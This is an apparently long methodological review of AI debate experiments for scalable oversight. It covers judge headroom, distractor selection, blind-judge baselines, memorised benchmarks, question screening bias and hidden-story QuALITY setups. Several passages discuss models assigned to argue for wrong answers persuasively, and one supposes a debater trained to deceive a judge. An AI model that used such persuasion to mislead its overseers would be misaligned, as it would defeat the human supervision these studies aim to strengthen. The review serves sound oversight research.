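Another group repeated part of this work on 100 GSM8K problems. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer with a supporting argument. They then tested four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and seven debaters, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and didn't consistently outperform the judge's unaided answers. More persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate.

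The experiment was too small to find a modest effect. With 100 questions per arm and an unaided accuracy of 75%, judge accuracy would have to rise by about 15 points for an unpaired test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Each debate also had only one turn, so the honest debater could not read the false argument and respond to it.

GPT-4o was one of the strongest models in the tournament but ranked low as a debater. Out of seven debaters, it came last with either Llama model as judge, sixth with GPT-3.5, and fifth with GPT-4o itself. GPT-3.5 came first with both GPT judges. Judges tended to prefer debaters from related models, which may explain part of this ranking, but not why GPT-4o did badly when judged by a copy of itself. Perhaps a model that sees clearly that an answer is wrong defends it less convincingly, and so loses the half of its debates in which it has to defend a wrong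 answer.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also used 100 GSM8K problems, with plausible wrong answers generated by a model. GPT-4o mini judged stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The benchmark measures how much better an adviser scores when arguing for the right answer than when arguing for the wrong one. A judge's prior knowledge inflates this difference, which is largest when the judge knows every answer and ignores the adviser. A useless procedure can therefore look excellent unless it is compared with the unaided judge, which the benchmark also includes.

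### Headroom and the choice of distractor

Kenton and colleagues chart unaided accuracy for each question set but don't print the values. For the closed sets, the only relevant figure they print is Pro 1.5's average of 84%, which left it 16 points of possible improvement as a judge. Weaker judges had more room to improve. On the image questions, Pro 1.5 scored 71%, which left 29 points, and debate still made no significant difference (p = 0.11). But both debaters were copies of the judge, so they were no better at answering the questions it got wrong.

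A rough calculation shows how much headroom MMLU might have left. If a judge scores 70% on the original four-option questions, its accuracy after an experimenter removes two of the wrong answers depends on how it responds when it doesn't know the answer and on which wrong answer remains.

| When the judge doesn't know | Four options | Two options, random distractor | Two options, most tempting distractor |
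|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses among all four | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| It rules out two and guesses between the rest | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The judge in the first row knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the other 40%, so it scores 80% with any distractor. The judge in the second row knows only 40% for certain but can always narrow the rest down to two options. If the distractor is drawn at random, this judge can rule it out on two-thirds of the questions it doesn't fully know. It guesses on the remaining third and gets half of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it doesn't fully know is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or 83%, and its overall accuracy is 90%. If the experimenter always keeps the tempting distractor, the judge has to guess on all of these questions and scores 70% overall.

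The same judge and exam can thus leave 10 points of headroom or 30. Real judges fall between the two rows, since models can usually rule out some wrong answers but not always two. The random draw that Kenton and colleagues used probably made their MMLU and GPQA questions easier than the reputation of the originals suggests.

The choice of distractor matters more when questions have more options. On a ten-option question, a judge who can rule out eight of the nine wrong answers is right 94% of the time if the distractor is picked at random, but only 50% of the time if it is the one the judge can't rule out. Picking distractors at random would therefore remove most of the difficulty of such a set.

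A tempting distractor also has drawbacks. The most plausible wrong answer is also the most likely to be defensible, or even right when the answer key is wrong. It attracts judges who hold a common misconception, which turns some guesses into confident errors, and it gives the dishonest debater better material. Debate might therefore help less on each question the judge can't answer, even though there are more of them. The tempting distractor is still the better choice on balance, provided somebody checks the answer key, because a supervisor needs help with plausible mistakes far more than with absurd ones.

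### Harder questions and trained judges

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes an experiment with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers as the distractor. GPT-4o argued both sides over three turns, and GPT-3.5 judged.

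The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, each fine-tuned on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For the baseline, the experimenters fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates. They tested both copies on 1,000 new questions. They ran each debate twice, swapping the order of the debaters, because language models often favour a side based on its position.

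| Judge | No debate | Debaters are copies of the judge's base model | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.9% | – | – |

The weaker judges gained between four and seven points from GPT-4o debaters. By an unpaired calculation, GPT-3.5's four-point gain is borderline, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. The other three gains are clearly larger than chance would produce. With GPT-4o debaters, GPT-4o mini scored within a point of GPT-4o alone, which is close to the goal of a sandwiching experiment. GPT-4o's three-point gain from judging debates between copies of itself wasn't significant.

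These judges had between 27 and 31 points of headroom, so harder questions did leave more room for debate to help. But no debater raised an untrained GPT-3.5 judge above the 69.2% baseline on the same questions. That comparison is slightly unfair because only the baseline judge had been fine-tuned, but it still suggests that extra headroom wasn't enough by itself.

Training judges only worked with good debates. Judges trained on debates between models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o didn't improve on the baseline. The experimenters guess that these judges learned to ignore the debates, which is sensible if the arguments are often bad.

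The trained GPT-3.5 judge was also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. One reader objected that the judge had trained on debates by GPT-4o, so debates by weaker models might confuse it merely because they were unfamiliar. The reply was that an untrained judge ranks the debaters in about the same order. This supports the ranking, but unfamiliarity may still have caused some of the trained judge's drop in accuracy with weaker debaters.

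Michael credits early results on MMLU to Charlie George of Elicit, a company that builds AI research tools, and calls them very preliminary. That is fair, since they come from a single experiment with one family of models. They are still the best evidence from this period that a weak judge can gain from debate when nothing is hidden from it.

### How far prior knowledge explains the weak results

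Prior knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because debate sometimes failed to help even when the judge had a lot left to learn. The clearest case is GPQA. A judge that knows about 20% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 40% on four-option questions and about 60% on two-option questions, leaving 40 points of possible improvement. GPT-4 gained nothing from debate there. The MMLU-Pro experiments also found no gain on GPQA, using a judge weaker than the debaters. The judges in those experiments had no training on debates, and GPQA has too few questions to train on.

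Debaters and judge both lacked most of the answers on GPQA and both had most of them on MMLU. In either case the debaters knew little that the judge didn't, which limits what debate can add. This small gap in knowledge explains more of the results than the judge's knowledge alone does. It explains why GPT-4 as judge gained nothing from debates between copies of itself on easy or hard question sets, and why Pro 1.5 gained nothing from debates between its own copies on image questions, even though it had 29 points of room to improve.

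That explanation doesn't account for Gemma 7B, which was the weakest judge and had the most to learn from Pro 1.5, yet became less accurate with debate. It also doesn't explain the mistakes of stronger judges. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates from closed sets in which Pro 1.5, as judge, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made an error of logic, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

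The 12 TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit the false answer. Those are faults in the question set, and a better judge might have made the same choice. In two others the honest debater argued badly, and in two more the judge overlooked part of the question. One was a logical error, and one could not be settled without outside information. The sample is small and covers only one judge, but hardly any of these failures suggest that the judge did not need help.

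#### Untrained judges

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models on answering questions directly, but seldom on judging an argument between two other models. A model may therefore be more practised at the baseline task than at judging a debate. The MMLU-Pro experiment supports this, since GPT-3.5 gained from debate only after fine-tuning. Kenton and colleagues also put six worked examples in the judge's instructions, but these made no consistent difference, which suggests that judges need more practice than a few examples provide.

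Training and prior knowledge aren't exclusive explanations, and Pro 1.5 may have lost accuracy on the closed sets for both reasons.

#### Debaters who concede

Developers train chat models to be honest, and these models often argue poorly for answers they can see are false. In the early GPT-4 experiments, debaters defending a wrong answer to an MMLU question sometimes conceded or pointed out the error they had put into their own argument. Changing the instructions didn't fix this. The team moved to questions about stories partly because a long story nearly always contains a quotation that seems to support the wrong answer.

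Concessions spoil an experiment, but they don't explain weak results well, because they usually help the judge. If debaters always conceded when they believed their side was wrong, a judge who followed the concessions would score the same as the debater model alone. Any judge weaker than the debaters would then appear to gain from debate, often a great deal, without weighing any arguments, and only a judge as good as the debaters would gain nothing. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that honesty training may have hampered their dishonest debaters, but they found the arguments in their transcripts cogent across a broad range of topics.

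The problem is more serious for the positive results on MMLU-Pro. A judge that has seen 500 debates with the right answers attached could learn to recognise from tone when a debater is arguing half-heartedly, without following the arguments about chemistry or law. That would raise accuracy as long as debaters were reluctant to lie, but it would fail against a debater trained to win. The paper lists honesty training among its limitations. Testing the judges against debaters trained to defend either side equally well would show how much of the gain remains.

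#### Copies of the same model

Most experiments in which a model judged debates between copies of itself found no benefit, but GPT-4o mini gained 4.7 points from debates between copies of its base model, which can't have known more facts than it did. That gain was about three-quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o debaters.

The debaters had more opportunity to reason than the baseline judge, because they wrote out arguments over three turns while the judge had learned to state an answer. A model can often solve a problem by writing out its reasoning that it gets wrong when it answers at once, so some of the gain may come from the judge seeing written reasoning, with or without a debate. GPT-3.5 gained only 0.6 points from debates between its own copies, perhaps because its reasoning was less reliable. A baseline judge that reasoned at the same length before answering would separate the effect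 of argument from the effect of extra reasoning.

The MMLU-Pro experiment also changed the questions' difficulty, the distractors and the judge's training all at once. Testing trained and untrained judges on the same questions, with both random and tempting distractors, would show how much each change contributed. If trained judges gained just as much with random distractors, the main problem with the earlier studies would be their judges. If the gain disappeared as the questions became easier, the main problem would be what those judges already knew.

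## Measuring and screening out what the judge already knows

Experimenters can measure a judge's prior knowledge by asking it the questions without a debate, by training a separate judge that never sees a debate, or by asking the same judge before and after each debate. Each method misses something, and the scores can be badly misleading if experimenters use them to decide which questions to keep.

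The simplest way to measure what the judge already knows is to have it answer the questions unaided. This gives one figure for the whole question set but doesn't show why the judge was right. The judge may have known the answer, guessed it, remembered the question from its training data, or noticed that one option looked more like a right answer than the other. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes an attempt to separate some of these causes for questions about a collection of documents. The researchers withheld the documents from six leading models, told them to guess when unsure, and sorted the right answers by type of question. Chance could explain right answers to only about 3% of the questions, because few of them offered just two possible answers. The researchers attributed right answers about specific names, dates and figures to memory. Sorting answers this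 way would explain much less about the usual debate questions, because a judge who knows nothing gets half of them right by guessing.

### A judge trained without debates

An unaided score stops being a fair baseline once the experimenter trains the judge. Suppose the right answer in some question set is usually the longer option. A judge trained on debates with the correct answers attached can learn this from the options alone, and its accuracy will rise even if it ignores every argument. A blind judge, like the baseline in the MMLU-Pro experiment, controls for this. It is a second copy of the model, trained on the same questions without the debates. The judge that sees debates could have learned anything the blind judge learns from the questions, so only the difference in their accuracy counts in favour of debate.

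Radhakrishnan (2023) used a blind judge in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which reports experiments with models derived from Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, with the answer options cut to two. Only the debaters could read the story. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and software marked which quotations came from the story. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters and the judge side by side on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others.

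| Training steps | Blind judge | Judge with debates | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 73.1% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 66.0% | 74.7% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 67.0% | 77.7% | 10.7 |

The final score of 77.7% is 28 points above guessing, but the blind judge got 17 of those points without seeing the debate or the story. With 500 questions, an unpaired comparison has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the lead over the blind judge is borderline before training and fairly secure after it.

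Training did not help the blind judge on new questions. Radhakrishnan found this unsurprising, since all the blind judge could do in training was memorise the answers to the training questions. The difference therefore grew because the debates improved, the judging of them improved, or both.

A blind judge's answers still don't show which questions the other judge could already answer, because the two are different models after training and a right answer from one is only weak evidence about the other. They also can't rule out the effect of cues such as a debater's half-hearted tone. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* took its baseline from Radhakrishnan, but that doubt about the MMLU-Pro gains remains.

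### Guessable options and memorised questions

Under the two-option model, a judge that scores 67% knows roughly a third of the answers. It can know some of them without having seen the stories, because the wording of some questions and options suggests the answer. One sample question that Radhakrishnan printed asks for the most "foolproof" way for a president to carry on an affair. One option is an elaborate plan involving an aide's adjoining hotel room. The other is to get his wife's permission, after which nothing else matters. The plan is the right answer, and most people would pick it without the article, because it sounds like something a journalist would call foolproof. Claude 2's training data may also have included some of the texts.

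In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) hid the question as well. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong answers added in MMLU-Pro, and machine-written distractors seem to differ from exam writers' options in ways a model can learn. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from the options alone. A judge fine-tuned on several hundred MMLU-Pro debates could learn the same cues, and comparing it with an untrained judge would make the improvement look like an effect of the debates. A trained blind judge was therefore the right baseline for that experiment.

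Chandak and colleagues note that a model able to answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it can read the question. Giving the judge more time to think doesn't reveal much more about what it can answer from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and question set when the models saw the questions, but in only 15 when they saw just the options.

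A separate problem is that the judge may have memorised the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, by giving them a few solved examples and a test question and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some of the models wrote out further questions from the same test, with options and correct answers, that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K this way, 35% of one version of GPQA and 7% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1% of each. Debate experiments have used all three tests.

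The researchers then rescored the models, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 question sets fell from 85% to 69%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The correction is rough because it counts only word-for-word reproduction, missing cases where a model recognises an answer without reciting it, and because it gives no credit for reproduced questions the model could have solved anyway. The contrast between the models is still informative enough for choosing a judge. A judge built on ERNIE would have memorised most GSM8K answers, so arguments could not help it with those questions.

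Removing individual memorised questions may not be enough. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded copies of test questions raises scores on other questions from the same test, though not on related tests. Training on the removed questions could therefore have raised the judge's unaided accuracy on those that remain.

Comparing a blind judge's accuracy before and after training helps to show whether it relies on patterns in the question set or on knowledge it already had. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, made this comparison on questions about images and videos, without showing the model the images or videos. They split each question set into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the parts so that every question was tested on a model that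 hadn't trained on it. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions generated from templates, accuracy rose from 25% to 43% because the model could learn patterns in the set, such as "2" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, a college-level set with images, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o could answer 52% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, mostly from knowledge it already had.

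Like the model on MMMU, Radhakrishnan's blind judge began well above chance and did not improve. This suggests that its 67% accuracy came from general knowledge and a sense of what is plausible, or perhaps from memory, rather than from a pattern in the wording of QuALITY's answer options.

### Asking the same judge twice

Unlike either kind of baseline, the before-and-after design that Carro and colleagues used can show whether a particular judge changed its mind. They wrote ten questions about each of ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. One question is about American policy on commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that a ban on supersonic passenger flights constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flight wasn't viable. Claude Opus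 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words.

The main debate condition had 92 human judges, each of whom read one debate. The judges first said whether they thought the technology existed at all. The researchers then formed two groups of roughly equal size, one whose general belief was true and one whose general belief was false, and randomly removed members from a group if it was too large. This balance lets the researchers detect debates that mislead people as well as debates that correct them. It also partly determines the judges' initial accuracy, which therefore doesn't measure what the public knows.

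The questions have a weakness that a trained blind judge would have exposed. For all ten technologies, the true general belief is that the technology exists or that scientists have achieved it, and each true statement fits that belief. A judge who noticed this pattern could answer nearly every question without knowing any of the facts. The human judges had little chance to notice it because they each saw only one debate and got no feedback. It is less clear whether the pattern influenced the models' answers.

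Corrections and losses can be counted separately because individual answers were recorded. The judges below are the people in the main debate condition and the five commercial models, with no induced beliefs.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | 37% |
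| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 | −6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | −43% |

The people gained 16 points and GPT-5.2 gained fewer than six, but GPT-5.2 gained a larger share of the points it could have gained. It corrected 43% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% for the people, and it switched away from far fewer right answers. The counts are small, and GPT-5.2's 30 wrong answers probably come from only about 15 questions, because the models judged nearly every debate with the arguments in both orders.

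Claude Sonnet 4 and the people each abandoned about one right answer in ten, but Claude had many more right answers to abandon. If the people had started at 85% and changed their answers at the same rates, they would have fallen to about 81%, and debate would have looked harmful to them too. Judges who started at 41% and changed their answers at GPT-5.2's rates would rise to 66%. The rates would vary somewhat with the questions, and the ones GPT-5.2 gets wrong are presumably harder than average. Still, the direction of the change depends so much on the starting score that it is a poor way to compare people with models.

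#### Starting below chance

The people's starting score of 41.3% was also below the 50% expected from guessing, while people in the other four conditions started between 50% and 52%. In two of those conditions, about 60% of the people held a true general belief, compared with 51% in the main condition, which may account for part of the difference. A group of 92 people who were all guessing would score at least that far from 50% about one time in eight. If the debates had merely prompted everyone to guess again, the expected score would have risen from 41.3% to 50%, and that rise is more than half of the observed gain.

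Two further conditions help to settle this, because people in them also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it in groups. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 changed to the right answer and 25 changed to the wrong one, a difference much larger than chance would normally produce. Debate therefore helped people by about ten points rather than sixteen, which closes a fifth of the headroom. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a matching result from an earlier experiment with the same before-and-after design, where accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates.

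When a model is asked the same question twice, its first answer can influence its second. Carro and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer when they asked for the final one and told it to take that answer into account, which may have discouraged corrections. They also told the models to think step by step after the debate but not before it, which could have raised the second score even if the debate was useless. They could have measured both effects with a group that answered twice under identical instructions with no debate in between, but the study had no such group.

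#### Judges with induced false beliefs

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their models began with little room to improve. Their conditions with induced beliefs avoid this problem by giving half of the judges true beliefs and the rest false ones. In these conditions, all five commercial models started with an accuracy between 50% and 54%, close to where the people started.

With equal room to improve, the models differed from one another more than they differed from people in how much they gained. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points, as much as the 324 people did, and GPT-4o gained seven. The other three models' scores rose or fell by less than two points. The gains by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o would be hard to explain if weaker models as a class couldn't use debates.

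GPT-5.2's results suggest that this test doesn't distinguish a judge that is persuaded from one that is following its instructions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when the induced belief was true and fell from 17% to 6% when it was false, so in both cases it moved towards the belief in its instructions. Each debater had to argue consistently from the view that the technology exists or from the view that it doesn't, so the debate made it obvious which statement matched the judge's assigned belief. The instructions also told the judge not to rely on its general knowledge. A judge that followed these instructions would produce this pattern whether or not it found the true argument convincing. The 13 corrections out of 30 in the condition without induced beliefs are better evidence about GPT-5.2, although there are few of them.

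The contrast in the paper's title, between humans who correct their judgments and weaker models that don't, therefore doesn't hold for commercial models in general. It holds better for the small open models, which started with much lower accuracy and then lost some of it. Much of that loss, though, came from the order of the arguments. With no induced belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true statement's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%.

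### Dropping the questions a judge gets right

Once experimenters have measured what the judge knows, they can remove the questions it can already answer, which can greatly reduce the number of questions they need. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the other 400 with 50% accuracy. Suppose also that debate raises accuracy on the unknown questions to 75% but makes the judge get 5% of the known ones wrong. On the full set, accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, and an unpaired test needs about 440 questions per arm to detect the change reliably. On the unknown questions alone, about 55 per arm are enough.

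A single test can't identify which questions the judge doesn't know. This judge gets 800 right, the 600 it knows and 200 lucky guesses. An experimenter who drops all 800 keeps 200 questions with a recorded score of zero. But the judge was only guessing on those 200, so it would get about 100 of them right if asked again without a debate. An experimenter who runs debates on this set and compares the result with the recorded zero will therefore credit debate with about 50 percentage points that come only from asking again. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme score usually score closer to the average when retested, because the first score was partly luck.

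*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) screened its questions against leading models, yet those models still scored above zero on the finished exam. The paper attributes this to noise, since a model can guess right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and warns that small changes near zero don't indicate much progress.

Repeated trials solve most of the problem. The experimenter asks the judge each question six times, three times with the two options in each order, and drops a question only if the judge gets it right every time.

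| Screening rule | Questions kept | Score recorded during screening | Score when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop if right on one trial | 200 | 0% | about 50% |
| Drop if right on all six trials | about 394 | about 49% | about 50% |

The stricter condition for dropping a question removes all the known questions and only about six of the 400 unknown ones, whereas the single trial removed half of them. Asking in both orders matters if the judge picks the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer. If the experimenter repeats a question in only one order, such a judge gives the same answer every time, and that answer is right for half of the unknown questions. When the experimenter swaps the options on those questions, the judge picks the wrong one.

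Some judges have stable hunches instead. A judge that always prefers the more detailed option will consistently get some questions it doesn't know right and others wrong, whichever order the options appear in. Screening removes the questions it gets right and leaves those on which its hunch is wrong. The experimenter therefore needs a fresh baseline, obtained by running the judge unaided again on the surviving questions, with the same instructions and opportunity to reason that it will have after a debate. A score near 50% on this run indicates guessing. A score far below 50% indicates consistent errors, in which case a gain from debate measures how well debate corrects them.

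Guessable options need a different screen, because the aim is to find questions whose answers anyone could guess. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question if most of three strong models can answer it from the options alone. Flags from a single model show similar overall patterns but are noisier. Brown and colleagues remove the most predictable questions in batches and retrain their blind model after each batch, because each removal changes the remaining patterns.

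They also compare each screened set with one from which they removed the same number of questions at random. Debate experiments could easily use the same control. On the full VSI-Bench, a trained model that could see the videos scored 12 points higher than one that couldn't. The gap grew to 17 points when they removed 54% of the questions using hand-written rules, but stayed at 12 when they removed as many at random. On MMMU, removing 100 questions with their automatic method changed the gap no more than random removal did.

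Screening out the questions a judge answers correctly raises the share of remaining questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of the 1,000 questions, including 30 that the judge knows. The judge will consistently be marked wrong on those 30, so repeating the trials won't remove them. Together with the mislabelled questions that the judge doesn't know, they make up about 12% of what is left after the six-trial screen and about 17% after a single-trial screen. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Someone with the relevant expertise should check the key after screening, when there are fewer questions to check and a larger share of them are faulty.

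Debate can persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer it already had. If screening removes every question the judge can already answer, the experiment can't measure how often this happens. When the results will inform a decision about whether to use debate at all, it makes sense to keep a random sample of those questions and report the loss in accuracy on them separately.

### Keeping only the questions debaters get right

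Experimenters may also want to drop questions the debaters can't answer, since neither side would have a sound argument. They usually do this by asking the debater model each question without a debate and keeping those it answers correctly. This creates a bias in favour of debate that is harder to notice than the one from screening judges.

When the debater model believes the right answer, the honest debater argues for what the model believes and the dishonest debater argues against it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they agree with. The experiment used subjective questions with no right answer, so the effect may be larger or smaller on factual questions. If the effect carries over, keeping only the questions that the debaters get right gives the honest debater an advantage on every question. This filter also removes questions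 where the model believes a false answer, which would give the dishonest debater the advantage.

Suppose the debaters believe the right answer on 800 of 1,000 questions and the wrong one on 200. The judge picks the right answer 80% of the time in the first group and 40% of the time in the second. Accuracy on the whole set is 72%, but an experimenter who keeps only the 800 will report 80%. Nobody could apply this filter in real use, because people would be using debate when they didn't know which of the model's answers were right. The filtered set also leaves out the errors that supervision is supposed to catch, so a judge could score 100% on it by asking the debater model for its opinion and believing it.

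Lucky guesses are a problem here too. Kenton and colleagues' debater answered 84% of the closed questions correctly. Under the two-option model, about a fifth of those correct answers were guesses, and filtering on a single trial would have kept all of the questions guessed correctly.

Applying both filters at once, by keeping only the questions that the judge got wrong and the debater got right, can create an apparent capability gap where none exists. Suppose the judge and debater are two copies of one model, and on 1,000 two-choice questions they know the same 600 answers and guess independently on the other 400. About 100 questions remain after filtering, with recorded scores of 0% for the judge and 100% for the debater. Both copies guessed on these questions, and each would score about 50% on a second attempt.

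The safer course is to test the debaters several times, keep all the questions, and report the results separately by how often the debaters were right. In Kenton and colleagues' results, debate's main advantage over a consultant free to choose its own side came on the questions where the debater model preferred the wrong answer. A filter on debater correctness would have removed all of those questions and hidden that advantage.

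## Hiding a source text from the judge

Screening takes many trials and can bias the result, but experimenters can avoid most of it by asking about a text the judge has never read. The debaters read a story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters quote. Even a very capable judge can't know what happened in an unfamiliar story, so its unaided accuracy should stay close to 50%.

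Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words each. Three-quarters of the texts are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an online archive of out-of-copyright books. The researchers built the set to test whether models could understand long documents, but it also suits debate.

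### Choosing the hard questions

Hired writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it. Pang and colleagues then tested every question on two groups. Five people read the question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole text with no time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the timed group got it wrong and most of the untimed group got it right. About half the questions qualified, and the writers earned a bonus for each one.

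The speed test removes questions that a keyword search can answer. It also removes some questions whose right answer can be guessed from its wording, because guessing that way takes little time. A model trained to answer without the texts scored 43% on the full set and 38% on the hard half, compared with 25% for random guessing. The hard questions are therefore less guessable than the rest, but some can still be guessed.

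A test with only five people is noisy, because a question that 60% of skimmers would get right still has about a one-in-three chance of three or more wrong answers, which is enough to count it as hard. Debate experiments usually add their own filters. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them.

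The untimed readers also picked the most tempting wrong option, which debate experiments generally keep as the distractor. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the distractor replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the ship does say that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. Both sides quoted that line as evidence, and the dishonest side would have had nothing to quote if the distractor had been less plausible.

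In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues told judges to trust only quotations that software had matched exactly to the story. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a plot that supports the wrong answer. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate.

### Judges with limited access to the text

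The first experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate, but they limited judges' reading time instead of hiding the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers each argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short extracts as support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, during which they could scroll through the whole story or click an extract to see its place in the text.

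The table shows the workers' accuracy, split by which earlier readers had found the distractor tempting.

| Distractor tempted | Text only | Text and extracts | Text, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Extracts raised accuracy by four to ten points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by two to five. Prior knowledge can't explain this. On the hard questions, the majority verdict of three untimed readers was right 89% of the time, so workers with only the text could have scored about 20 points higher.

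The writers had worked separately, so neither side responded to the other. The two-turn experiment added rebuttals, gave judges up to five minutes with the text, and used better judges, the top 16 of 32 pilot participants. These judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the text and extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences weren't significant. Headroom was smaller, at about 15 points. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, also seemed open to honest disagreement.

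In the two-turn experiment, even the baseline judges saw the extracts that the two sides had chosen. The experiment therefore tested whether arguments help judges who already have a good selection of quotations, which is a harder test than whether a debate helps judges who have seen none of the text.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

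Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The result is borderline, and the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates began and the participants changed over time. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as the human debaters and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

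Before the debates, judges nearly always put their confidence between 45% and 55%. If their accuracy was also about 50%, they had 42 points of headroom below the estimated maximum of 92.5%. But a person who reports 52% confidence may be right more often than that. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges who had to choose an answer to similar questions scored 60%. The true headroom was therefore perhaps nearer 30 points, which is still plenty.

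### Stronger models and trained debaters

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters. For each argument, it wrote 16 drafts and submitted the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Judge | No story, no debate | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
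| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

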